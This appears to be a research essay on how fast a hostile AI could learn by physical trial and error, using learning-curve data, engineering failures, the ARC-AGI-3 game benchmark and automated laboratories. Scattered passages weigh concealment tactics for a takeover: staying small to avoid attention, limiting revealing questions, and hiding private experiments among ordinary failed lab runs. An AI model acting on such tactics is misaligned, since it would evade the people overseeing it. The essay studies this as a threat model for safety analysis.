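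The data covered 152 monthly series on labour productivity and the overall fall in cost for more than 500 products. On average, experience and a general trend over time each accounted for about half of the fall, though products differed widely. The trend reflects improvements that don't depend on making the product itself, such as methods borrowed from other industries. An AI could learn many of these by reading about them, but building its own units faster wouldn't make other industries invent them sooner. If half of the saving comes from this trend, a programme run at ten times the speed would need more than a tenth of the time to bring costs down as far. The car plant showed no such trend, but its records cover only one year, which gave outside advances little time to affect it.

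Even the half associated with experience is not all learning. Economists long treated the Liberty ships, which were welded cargo ships built during the war, as the cleanest example of learning by doing. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 273 days and 1.7 million hours of labour. The last, just over two years later, took 48 days and fewer than half a million hours. Earlier researchers had no good data on equipment, so they counted the berths on which the yards built ships as a measure of it. That number hardly changed, so the gains seemed to come from workers learning.

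Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found in archival records that the Calship yard had kept adding cranes, welding gear and workshops. The money approved for the original berths was only about a third of the total. The large investments followed sudden increases in government orders, such as the one after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the yard had begun its first ships before it was finished. These facts suggest that the added equipment was not mainly a product of learning, as it would have been if managers had learned from experience what to buy. After accounting for equipment, falling quality and a few smaller factors, Thompson found that learning explained almost none of the productivity gain. In the journal article of the same title, Thompson (2001) concluded more moderately that estimates of learning depend heavily on the equipment data and that part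 of the gain came from lower quality.

If Thompson is right, the early ships took longer largely because the yards lacked cranes and workshops, which neither cleverness nor copying could have replaced. A hostile AI would therefore still face a delay, but much of it would come from building facilities rather than from learning. Someone who already had a finished yard could have started much further down the learning curve.

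Equipment doesn't explain every case. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina studied Boeing's main B-17 plant in Seattle, where labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Nearly all the new buildings and machinery were in place by the end of 1942. Boeing had planned for the plant to build 75 aircraft a month, but the plant delivered 362 in March 1944. The workers had not become more skilled either. The experienced craftsmen had enlisted or become supervisors, and most of their replacements had been in a factory job for only a year or two.

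Work did move through the building faster. An airframe spent about a month and a half there in late 1942 and half a month in 1944. The plant's head of tooling gave much of the credit to tools that made parts interchangeable, so that assemblers no longer had to rework them to fit. Mishina thinks the learning took place in the production system as a whole. He also found that labor hours per airframe rose again when Boeing cut production, reaching 21,357 by December 1944. He therefore doubted that accumulated output was the real cause of the earlier gains, although Lafond and colleagues did not find the same pattern across their larger set of products.

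Pressure to produce more may be part of the answer. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) points out that the military gave orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, which makes experience appear to raise productivity more than it does. To avoid this bias, he used changes in demand for whole classes of aircraft, such as bombers, because those changes followed military strategy. Each extra 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. In plants already working close to capacity, productivity grew 60–100% more over the following year than in other plants. Managers at the plants near capacity adopted production lines, sent more work to outside plants and worked to reduce absenteeism.

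So experience gave people the opportunity to improve, and they took it when they had to. A hostile AI would presumably look for improvements all the time, without the pressure of a war. But if running at full capacity also exposes problems, an AI that kept its operation small to avoid attention would learn more slowly.

### Forgetting

Learning can also fade. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied between 4 and 42 a year. By the 112th aircraft, the labour needed had fallen to about a sixth of what the first one took. It then rose again, though under Wright's law it should have kept falling as total output grew.

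Benkard explains the rise by letting experience wear off. Each month the company keeps a fraction $\delta$ of its experience and adds the aircraft it has just built:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

He estimates $\delta$ at about 0.96 a month, so 61% of the experience held in January is left a year later. Once the formula allows for forgetting, doubling the remaining experience cuts labour by 35–40%, much more than Wright's 20%. In an ordinary learning curve, fast learning combined with forgetting looks like slow learning. A later version of the airliner further reduced the usable experience, because only about 70% of the production tasks were the same.

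The equation implies that, at a constant rate of production, experience stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly output. For $\delta = 0.96$, this happens at 25 months' worth of production. A company that built one aircraft a month would never have more than 25 aircraft's worth of experience, even after 20 years. If this applied to a hostile AI, spreading its trials thinly to avoid notice would limit how much it could ever learn.

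This loss of know-how probably wouldn't affect an AI in the same way. Benkard links it mainly to layoffs and staff turnover. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers move into vacant posts or displace junior colleagues, and one change could set off as many as ten others, so people kept having to learn new jobs. An AI can store its records and its own trained state indefinitely, though its human helpers could still leave and its tools would still wear out. The evidence on forgetting among people is also mixed. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found far less forgetting in the wartime shipyards than earlier researchers had, and possibly none. At the car plant, Levitt and colleagues estimated a loss of 3–7% a week, but allowing for it barely improved the fit of their learning curve.

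### Why some designs improve slowly

Wright's law describes a pattern without explaining it. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derive it from a simple model of trial and error. A product consists of many components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects $d$ components in all, itself included, as when a thicker shaft needs a different bearing. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

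1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the change if their combined cost has fallen, and otherwise discard it.

Take a single component whose cost can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If its cost is now $c$, the chance that a new draw is cheaper is also $c$, and a successful draw cuts the cost in half on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore

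$$c \times \frac{c}{2} = \frac{c^2}{2}.$$

As the component gets cheaper, improvements become rarer and smaller. After many attempts, the cost falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of attempts. This is Wright's law with attempts in place of units produced.

Dependence between components makes success much less likely, because the new costs have to be low together. If $d$ components have a combined cost $C$ of no more than 1, the chance of a cheaper draw is

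$$\frac{C^d}{d!}.$$

Suppose each component already costs 0.1. One that stands alone improves in 1 attempt out of 10. Two that depend on each other improve in 1 out of 50, and three in about 1 out of 220. In the long run the cost follows

$$c(t) \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)},$$

where $\gamma$ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. When $\gamma d = 3$, the learning rate is about 20%, the figure Wright made familiar. The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate.

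Real components differ in how many others they affect. A component can improve when someone changes it or changes another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. The component that improves slowest even by its easiest route limits how fast the whole product improves. If there is only one such bottleneck, progress in the model nearly stops for long periods between sudden large improvements. Anyone watching a hostile AI work through such a problem could easily misjudge how close it was to succeeding.

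A cleverer designer could depart from this model in several ways, most obviously by not choosing changes at random. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer "should be able to do better" by drawing on science and on earlier designs. They also note that $\gamma$ depends partly on how good the inventors are, and that a new design can reduce $d$ by making components less dependent on each other. Lowering either could greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Cutting the cost to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many attempts when $\gamma d = 3$, but only about 32 times as many when $\gamma d = 1.5$.

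The model also counts attempts, which don't have to be finished products. A designer with a good simulation could make millions of attempts for each thing it built.

The fourth step is harder to get around, because it assumes that the designer learns the true cost of every change. A designer whose simulation left out a dependency, such as the one between Karvonen's tailstock and the thin brass rod, would underestimate $d$ and keep changes that fail in the workshop. How often this happens has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the model. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing their predictions with the histories of real designs but don't do so.

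### The failures that came before the curve

All of these curves start with a product that already worked. Boeing's first B-17 flew in 1935, in a competition for an army contract. The only one in existence, it crashed on its first official test flight, which disqualified the company. Boeing then got an order for 13 test aircraft and went on to build 134 of the bombers before the production version. Mishina's curve begins after that, in September 1941. The car plant built a few dozen prototypes a week before full production, to find the major problems and train the workers. The prototypes had extremely high defect rates, and Levitt and colleagues left them out because there were so few and they varied so much.

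A hostile AI would have to get through this earlier stage for anything new it built, and learning curves can't show how many attempts that takes. The curves also matter less for a plan that needs only a few devices than for one that needs many, such as a robot workforce to replace human labour.

Production records also don't show how many failures an outsider would notice. The closest measure is the car plant's warranty costs. Each recorded defect added about 48 cents to a car's later warranty costs, so the 60 or so extra defects on an early car added less than $30. Most cars had no claim in their first nine months, including cars on which the plant's software had recorded dozens of defects.

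The Liberty ships failed much more publicly. More than a tenth of them developed fractures, some disastrous, and the ships that a yard had built with the least labour were the most likely to crack. Thompson attributes this to poor supervision and to bonuses that rewarded welders for working fast. If a hostile AI had been practising in one of those yards, investigators could have blamed its cracked hulls on the same ordinary causes.

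## Engineering case studies: which failures could have been foreseen

Learning curves leave out the failures that come before a product works, but engineers often find out afterwards exactly what caused each one. We can then ask whether an AI that had read everything and overlooked nothing would have needed the trial to discover the cause.

### Where laboratory work can replace trials

Learning before doing means solving a problem through theory, simulation or laboratory work before running the real process. In *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning* (1994), Gary Pisano tested when this saves time, using 23 projects in which drug companies developed a manufacturing process. Some of the drugs came from conventional chemistry and others from biotechnology, which uses living cells. In each group, he looked at whether projects with more emphasis on laboratory experiments finished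 sooner.

Extra laboratory work seemed to shorten projects in chemistry but not in biotechnology. Pisano (1996), in *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology*, attributes the difference to chemists understanding their processes deeply enough to learn in the laboratory what would happen in the plant. Biotechnology was closer to an art, and Pisano concluded that it depended much more on learning by doing in the factory. With only 23 projects, the comparison can't rule out other differences between the two industries, but engineers still describe the same difficulty three decades later.

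In November 2025 AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published an explanation of why fermentation is harder to scale up than chemistry. Large tanks are harder to stir evenly than small ones, so oxygen, acidity and temperature vary from place to place, and microbes may respond by changing their metabolism, which alters the yield. Large tanks also have more surface to sterilise, so stray microbes get in more easily. The article promotes BioMADE, an organisation that is building pilot plants and so has an interest in showing that they are needed. But its example company, Geno, which uses microbes to make an ingredient of nylon, still has to run several large production campaigns after imitating large-tank conditions in small experiments. A company that wants to rent a large tank may wait more than a year.

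García Martín (2024), a scientist at Berkeley Lab, estimated that engineering a cell to make a product takes about ten years, and that all but six and a half months of that is spent adjusting genes and growing conditions whose effects nobody can predict. With perfect prediction, the work would go about 18 times as fast. He contrasted this with aircraft, which engineers can simulate before they build them.

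So the second premise can be true in one field and false in another. A hostile AI could favour plans in well-understood fields. It could also improve the theory in a poorly understood field, as García Martín's group is trying to do with machine learning, but somebody would have to run experiments to get the data.

### Twenty-two surprises in two factories

Machines often fail in a new factory even when their designers understand the science well. To find out why, von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, followed two machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed to help attach chips to circuit boards in its own factories. The profiler used a laser to check the size and position of tiny dots of solder paste. The placer, a robot arm with a camera, then set each chip's metal legs on the dots.

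After installation, users ran into 27 problems that were serious enough to fix and whose causes the engineers had found. People had known about five beforehand. For each of the other 22, von Hippel and Tyre asked where the information that could have prevented it had been during the design work.

| Where the information was | Surprises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The designers had it but did not use it | 10 | Solder paste could push a chip sideways |
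| The factory had it but the designers did not | 5 | Some circuit boards were yellow |
| It arose later, from people using the machine | 5 | Operators needed a quicker way to correct positions |
| It arose later, from other engineers | 2 | A thinner coating on the boards confused the laser |

The placer's camera located metal patterns on each board. It worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory, where some boards were light yellow and the patterns didn't stand out against them. The sample boards the factory had sent the designers all happened to be green. The designers never asked whether the colour varied, and the factory staff didn't know that it mattered.

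In the solder case, the designers knew that real boards would carry dots of solder paste. They used adhesive tape in the laboratory instead, because using solder would have meant following costly rules on hazardous materials. The paste dots turned out to be firm enough to push a chip sideways if its legs landed on their slopes.

Both mistakes were harder to foresee than they seem once explained. A circuit board has many properties besides colour, such as weight, flexibility and chemical composition. Colour became relevant only when the designers chose a camera, and yellow became a problem only because the camera and lighting they chose couldn't cope with it. Engineers often change such choices during a project, and each change makes different facts relevant. When they run the machine in the factory, they don't have to guess which facts matter, because a bad fit causes an obvious fault. Most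 of the misfits that were there from the start were discovered within a month of installation.

### What more memory and attention would have caught

An AI would probably do best on the ten surprises for which the designers already had the information. It could list every difference between the laboratory and the factory, and it would be unlikely to miss the use of tape in place of solder. It would still have to work out the effect of that difference, which might require measuring the paste or running a trial with it. But it could run that trial in a laboratory, where no outsider would see a failure.

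The AI would need to ask for the five facts that only the factory had. It could ask about every property of the boards and ask again after each design change, which no human team would have the patience to do. A hostile AI might have to limit its questions, since people could wonder why it was asking.

Checking everything also produces false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has 1,000 properties that might matter and its factory has another 1,000. That gives a million pairings of a machine property with a factory property, any of which could cause a problem. If the AI wrongly suspects one harmless pairing in 1,000, it has about 1,000 false alarms mixed in with a few real problems. It would have to test or design around each suspected pairing.

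The last seven facts didn't exist yet, so better memory wouldn't have revealed them. Some months after the profiler arrived, for example, engineers thinned the plastic coating on the boards to solve an unrelated problem. The laser then passed through the coating and reflected off metal inside the board, which made the measurements unreliable. An AI that reviewed every change in the factory might have caught this in time. Some of the users' requests would matter less to an AI that ran the machine itself, since retyping coordinates wouldn't bother it. In a takeover, though, people trying to stop the AI would make changes of their own.

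Perfect use of existing information would therefore have prevented at most 15 of the 22 surprises, leaving two on the profiler and five on the placer. The true preventable share may be lower, because the count leaves out problems whose cause the engineers hadn't yet found, and those were presumably harder to foresee.

These designers, however, had no reason to try to foresee every fault, because someone can repair a factory machine when it stops. Von Hippel and Tyre expect companies to put more effort into anticipating faults when the consequences of failure are more serious, as the designers of nuclear power plants do. A hostile AI that expected one failure to expose it would have good reason to rely far more on checks, generous safety margins and parts that other people had already proved in use.

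Diagnosing a failure usually requires seeing the machine. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, returned to the same 27 problems and found that the engineers had understood only two without looking for themselves. In one case, the placer's accuracy kept drifting. Over the telephone, the engineer guessed that the users were programming it wrongly, but they assured him that they weren't. When he finally visited, he noticed at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose, which the users could easily have checked if anyone had known to ask.

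The engineers drove between the laboratory and the plant 61 times in all, and each trip took two to three hours. An AI with its own cameras and sensors in the plant could save that time, but if it had to rely on what unwitting helpers told it, it would be stuck just as the engineer was when working by telephone.

### Why the designers trusted one atomic bomb untested

First attempts sometimes succeed. The United States developed two kinds of atomic bomb during the Second World War. The gun-type bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, while the implosion bomb used explosives to compress plutonium. The Americans dropped the gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one, but they tested the implosion design in the New Mexico desert before using it.

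Los Alamos historian Alan Carr explains in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (Carr, 2020) that the laboratory had rigorously tested every component of the gun-type bomb, and that separate experiments had confirmed the uranium would react explosively. He calls the bomb's success "a mathematical certainty". Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* adds that the designers had field-tested prototypes and had no uranium to spare for a full test. It is easier to be as certain as Carr after the event. If the designers had put the odds of success at 90%, the uranium shortage might still have persuaded them to go ahead without a full test, and the bomb would most likely have worked anyway.

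Nobody had that kind of confidence in implosion. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the staff saw by late 1943 that they would have to test it because the method was so far from existing practice. They disagreed substantially about how powerful the explosion would be, and only a real explosion could settle the disagreement. The test used up the country's entire supply of plutonium. The designers of the gun-type bomb seem to have been able to divide their uncertainty into questions that smaller experiments could answer, but some questions about implosion concerned the whole device.

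Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, gave another reason for it in a 1945 report that Carr quotes. If the first implosion bomb failed over enemy territory, the Americans would lose the advantage of surprise and might hand the enemy the plutonium. A hostile AI that was unsure of its plan would have the same reason to rehearse, but rehearsing might expose the plan. Testing parts separately would reveal less but still take time. A large laboratory skipped only the last trial of the gun-type bomb, after spending about two years on the earlier ones under wartime secrecy.

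### Three lost rockets

SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets between March 2006 and August 2008. The first leaked fuel, caught fire and fell onto a reef near the launch site. Within days, Elon Musk said that human error was probably to blame, since technicians had worked on a pipe fitting the day before. Brian Berger's *Falcon 1 Failure Traced to a Busted Nut* (2006) reports that a government review board instead concluded that a five-dollar aluminium nut had cracked because of corrosion beneath its surface.

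The rocket had stood for long periods in the heat and humidity of a Pacific island, and contact with a stainless steel fitting may have made the corrosion worse. Engineers knew long before 2006 that aluminium can corrode where it touches steel, so a careful check of every joint could well have identified the aluminium nut as a risk. Finding the crack would have been much harder, because it wasn't visible to the naked eye and an inspection the day before launch found the nut intact. SpaceX switched to stainless steel nuts, which were cheaper.

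The second rocket reached space but not orbit. Spaceflight Now published Musk's account of what happened:

1. The first-stage engine pushed the rocket sideways as it shut down, and the rocket turned five times as fast as the engineers' maximum estimate.
2. The first stage hit the nozzle of the second-stage engine as the two separated.
3. The second stage swung back hard towards its course, which made the liquid oxygen slosh in its tank.
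4. The sloshing and the steering reinforced each other until the engine could no longer draw propellant.

SpaceX had simulated the sloshing before the flight and expected the steering to damp it, but the simulation left out the collision and the hard turn. An AI could have simulated many more things going wrong, or added baffles to the tank to limit sloshing, as SpaceX did afterwards. The AI couldn't have looked up how the engine shut down in flight, because SpaceX hadn't measured that.

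Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX lays out its to-do list before next Falcon 1 launch* reports that the company's review of a single flight found eight faults, only one of which had kept the rocket from orbit. Musk declared the test phase over.

The third rocket had a new engine, cooled by fuel running through channels in its walls. Fuel left in the channels at shutdown kept producing a little thrust, which drove the first stage into the second just after they separated. Musk said in a statement carried by SatNews (2008) that this thrust had barely shown up in ground tests because the pressure in the engine was only about 10 pounds per square inch, less than the 14.5 of the air around the test stand. In the vacuum of space, the same pressure was enough to cause the collision.

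SpaceX had expected some leftover thrust, but not for so long. A slightly longer wait before separation would have saved the rocket. Analysis had the best chance of preventing this loss. The designers knew that the channels held fuel, and they had just learned from the second flight that an engine could shut down differently in flight. A cautious designer could have lengthened the wait without knowing the exact thrust.

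The Falcon 1 failures also had precedents. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* reports that sloshing propellant sent a Jupiter missile out of control in the 1950s, soon after its programme manager had insisted it had no such problem. In the 1960s, leftover thrust carried an Atlas missile past its warhead and made a Thor run into its payload. The article's parallel for the first Falcon 1 failure is weaker, because the aluminium tubing on the early Atlas had melted rather than corroded.

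According to the article, nobody wrote these lessons down, and they are being lost as the engineers who learned them die. If so, an AI that had read every document available in 2006 would have missed them, though it could still have worked some of them out from physics. SpaceX clearly knew about sloshing, since it had simulated it. People also don't always apply the lessons they know. After a chafed wire destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, special teams inspected the wiring of existing rockets, but a chafed wire still destroyed a Titan in 1998. An AI's memory and attention would help a lot with lapses like that.

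SpaceX explained its third launch failure within a week, and its fourth rocket reached orbit less than two months after the third was lost. The gap between the second and third launches had been 16 months, which Musk attributed mainly to developing the new engine. He also said, in The Space Review's *Looking (far) ahead*, that it was better to learn the lesson with the small Falcon 1 than with the much larger Falcon 9. A hostile AI could likewise make its mistakes on small, cheap versions of what it was building, as long as the faults that mattered also appeared at that size.

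### How typical these cases are

Hindsight makes these failures look easier to foresee than they were, so a fairer test is to compare what engineers predicted before launch with what happened. NASA's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, which uses a database of launches from 1980 to 2017, reports that new rockets have failed significantly more often on early flights than formal risk assessments predicted. According to the study, these assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after testing and flight have removed many of the early causes of failure. An AI could correct the odds for this, but it couldn't work out which part to fix just from knowing that a rocket has a one-in-three chance of failing.

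Falcon 1's record was bad but not extraordinary. After the rocket's first loss, The Space Review counted the first orbital launch of each family of rockets and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures. In another count in The Space Review, experienced companies lost 33% of their new rockets on the first launch, while novices lost 73% on the first and 57% on the second. If the two flights were independent, a novice had an 88% chance of losing at least one of them. An AI that had somehow absorbed everything the experienced companies knew might still have a one-in-three chance of losing a new rocket on its first launch.

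These counts are old, and first flights have become more reliable. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* found three failures in ten maiden flights between 2000 and about 2013. Payload (2025) reports that Europe's Ariane 6 partially failed on its first flight in July 2024, while Blue Origin's New Glenn had a nearly flawless one in January 2025, though it lost the booster it had hoped to land. But Blue Origin had announced New Glenn in 2016, and the first-stage engines had already flown on another company's rocket, so much of the trial and error came before the first launch, as it did with the gun-type bomb.

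Famous cases are also a biased sample. People study Falcon 1 because SpaceX survived to fix it. In 2008 Musk wanted to always have enough money for three more launches. A company that could afford only two launches would have left behind two failures and no success to compare them with. The two factory machines also eventually succeeded.

A plan that needs several new technologies has worse odds than any one of them alone. If a takeover depended on three new systems, and each had a 70% chance of working first time, as rockets did after 2000, all three would work only about 34% of the time. An AI might be a far better engineer than the people who built those rockets, but for the combined odds to reach 90%, each system would need about a 97% chance of working first time. Where the AI couldn't reach that level by analysis, it would have a strong reason to run a trial.

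## Experiments on AI systems that learn by trying

An AI that can't avoid trials can still save time by needing fewer of them or by running many at once. If it needs $N$ trials, runs $k$ at a time and waits a time $t$ for each result, the trials take roughly

$$T = \frac{N}{k} \times t.$$

A more sample-efficient learner needs fewer trials ($N$). More equipment lets it run more trials at once ($k$), and simulation can shorten the time per trial ($t$) by replacing a slow physical trial with a quick calculation. The learner can't use the results of one trial to plan another that runs at the same time, so raising $k$ often raises $N$ too.

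Suppose a task needs 100 one-week trials. An AI could save 50 weeks either by learning the same amount from 50 trials or by running all 100 two at a time. Only the first option also leaves fewer failures for people to notice.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

AI systems have usually needed far more experience than people to learn a task. AlphaZero, for example, needed more games of Go than a professional could play in a lifetime. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, released a benchmark that compares how much experience people and AI need to learn a task.

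*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small computer games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few keys or clicks. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim from what each move does. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the benchmark includes only games that at least two of them finished. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes.

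The scoring counts moves. If a typical successful person needed $h$ moves to complete a level and the AI needed $a$, the AI scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a small bonus for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. Thinking between moves is free, however long it takes, so the score reflects the number of trials and leaves out time.

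The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Testers stop a run at five times the number of moves a human takes, and a level finished just before that point would still earn about 4%. An average of 0.5% therefore means the model left most levels unfinished.

Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that they often saw which move had caused a change but drew the wrong general rule from it. They also mistook games for others they knew from training, and sometimes completed a level without understanding how, which left them stuck on the next. Extra moves would have been of limited use because the models misinterpreted the moves they had already made.

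Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record in July. The table draws on that article, ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal's (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2026*. It separates the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, from set-ups adapted to one developer's models.

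| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two set-ups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard one, GPT-6 Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapted one also preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that this helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the test software had been discarding the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had therefore been losing its early observations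 of the game.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory accounts for most of the gap. In the standard set-up, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted set-up, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Lockheed had a similar problem when it lost experienced workers and had to pay again for lessons it had already learned. A hostile AI that controlled its own software could give itself the better memory, but one working inside somebody else's product would have only the information that the product kept.

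In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it won. The people were not experts, and neither they nor the model had seen the games before. On this kind of task, the best AI now needs about half as many trials as an ordinary person. Smaller models are still far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.8% in October and a small model from Thinking Machines scoring 2.6% in November.

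### How a model saves moves

A model can save moves by building a simulation of the game while playing it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models do this. A model identifies which cells form objects, then writes a program that predicts how each move will change them. It checks the program against the moves it has already made, plans inside the program, and revises it when the real game behaves differently. Most bad plans then fail inside the program, without using any moves in the real game.

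With two Claude models, this method scored 99% on the easier public games. At the time, the best standard score on the hidden games was 7.8%. Repetition helped somewhat, because whenever the first model scored below 80 on a game, a stronger one played it again and Zeng and colleagues kept the better result. The final score leaves out the moves from the discarded attempt, which would have been extra trials in the real world.

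GPT-6 Astra worked much the same way when testers let it run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the board. This is learning before doing, as Pisano's chemists practised it, except that the model had to discover the theory as it went.

The games suit this method unusually well. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so a short program can capture the rules exactly. The game also doesn't change while the player thinks. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. People resisting a takeover would keep acting while the AI worked out its next move.

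Some of the learning may also have happened before the test. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that AI models had trained on puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC benchmarks, perhaps on enormous numbers of generated ones. If developers did the same with games between March and November, the move counts leave out most of the practice. Memorising solutions wouldn't be enough, because the hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones, and human players also bring a lifetime of other experience. But a hostile AI could not get this kind of practice for a task that nobody could turn into a game.

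Testers can replay every move in these games, often next to the model's reasoning, but only because they control the computer.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

AI research is a more realistic kind of digital trial, because each experiment uses expensive computing power and the researcher must choose which ones to run. Good choices can make many experiments unnecessary, as with the machine that had 1,000 possible faults. But if the researcher never thinks of the right idea, efficient experiments only rule out the wrong ideas sooner.

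Computing power limits how many such trials can run at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record high in August 2026. The rise coincided with wider use of the company's coding agent and with more available computing power. Computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles are removed. The company that owns the computers can see these experiments if it looks, but disappointing results are routine in research, and each person now has more results to review.

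### Thirty thousand mixtures in six months

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of A-Lab, which in 2023 combined computer predictions, published recipes and robots to make inorganic materials. Its builders originally reported 41 new compounds in 17 days. In 2024, Leeman and colleagues argued that automated analysis had misread the X-ray measurements and that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. If they are right, the robots made the trials much faster, but the software misinterpreted the results.

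Success was easier to measure in a later project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The project used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict from theory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 tried to make a standard test protein more cheaply. The protein glows green, so the robots could measure how much each mixture produced.

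GPT-5 designed the first mixtures from its training, without being given any example data. Ginkgo's robots combined the ingredients in tiny wells, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. Six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures. The cost fell to $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the best published figure of $698, and the yield per litre was 27% higher.

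This project saved time mainly by running trials in parallel. Such laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*. GPT-5 used far more trials than any team working by hand could manage. Because people had no comparable chance to try 30,000 mixtures, the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 needed fewer trials than they would have.

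Six rounds of 20 hours come to five days, which is about 3% of the six months. Preparation, queues for the robots and improvements to the process could all have taken up some of the rest. The last three rounds took two months in total. A later project with more robots and better preparation might therefore go much faster. As long as each round waits for the previous one, though, the bacteria's machinery sets a minimum of several days, so Amodei's "irreducible" repetitions look quite short in this case.

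People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 flagged that identical mixtures were giving very different results, the staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them. They also bought ingredients it suggested and, between the third and fourth rounds, improved the bacterial extract and switched to a different DNA template.

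Performance jumped in the fourth round, but GPT-5 had just gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from its own trials. GPT-5 had anticipated several of the ingredients in that paper before reading it, so it wasn't simply copying.

The best recipe for one protein also didn't work equally well for others. Smith and colleagues tried one of the leading mixtures on twelve more proteins. A standard laboratory test clearly showed only six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. As with the car plant's third variant, the know-how only partly transferred, and improving the rest would probably take more trials.

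Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only two sugars and produced no protein. Smith and colleagues found both errors after the robots had run the plates. But thousands of correctly designed mixtures also performed poorly, as expected in a search for a better recipe. If an AI had been using some of those wells to learn something for itself, the staff could have seen every bad result and had no reason to be suspicious. They would have had a better chance of noticing an ingredient that didn't belong, because the software allowed only listed ingredients and people had to supply them.

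### How many experiments a good algorithm saves

Researchers use two measures to compare automated laboratories. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, explain them in a review of the field. The acceleration factor measures how many fewer experiments an algorithm needs to reach a given result:

$$AF = \frac{\text{experiments the reference method needs}}{\text{experiments the algorithm needs}}.$$

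The enhancement factor is the best result the algorithm has found divided by the best result random choice has found after the same number of experiments. If random choice finds a material with a strength of 10 after 50 experiments and the algorithm finds one with a strength of 15, the enhancement factor is 1.5.

*Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) reports that its method reduced the number of experiments needed by a factor of three to six compared with random selection. A search that needs 300 random experiments would need only 50 to 100. The algorithm chose each experiment using earlier results and information about which crystal structures had formed. The saving depended on how a scientist directed the work.

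The comparison is with random choice, though, and a good materials scientist doesn't choose at random, so an acceleration factor of six could mean a large advantage over people or none at all.

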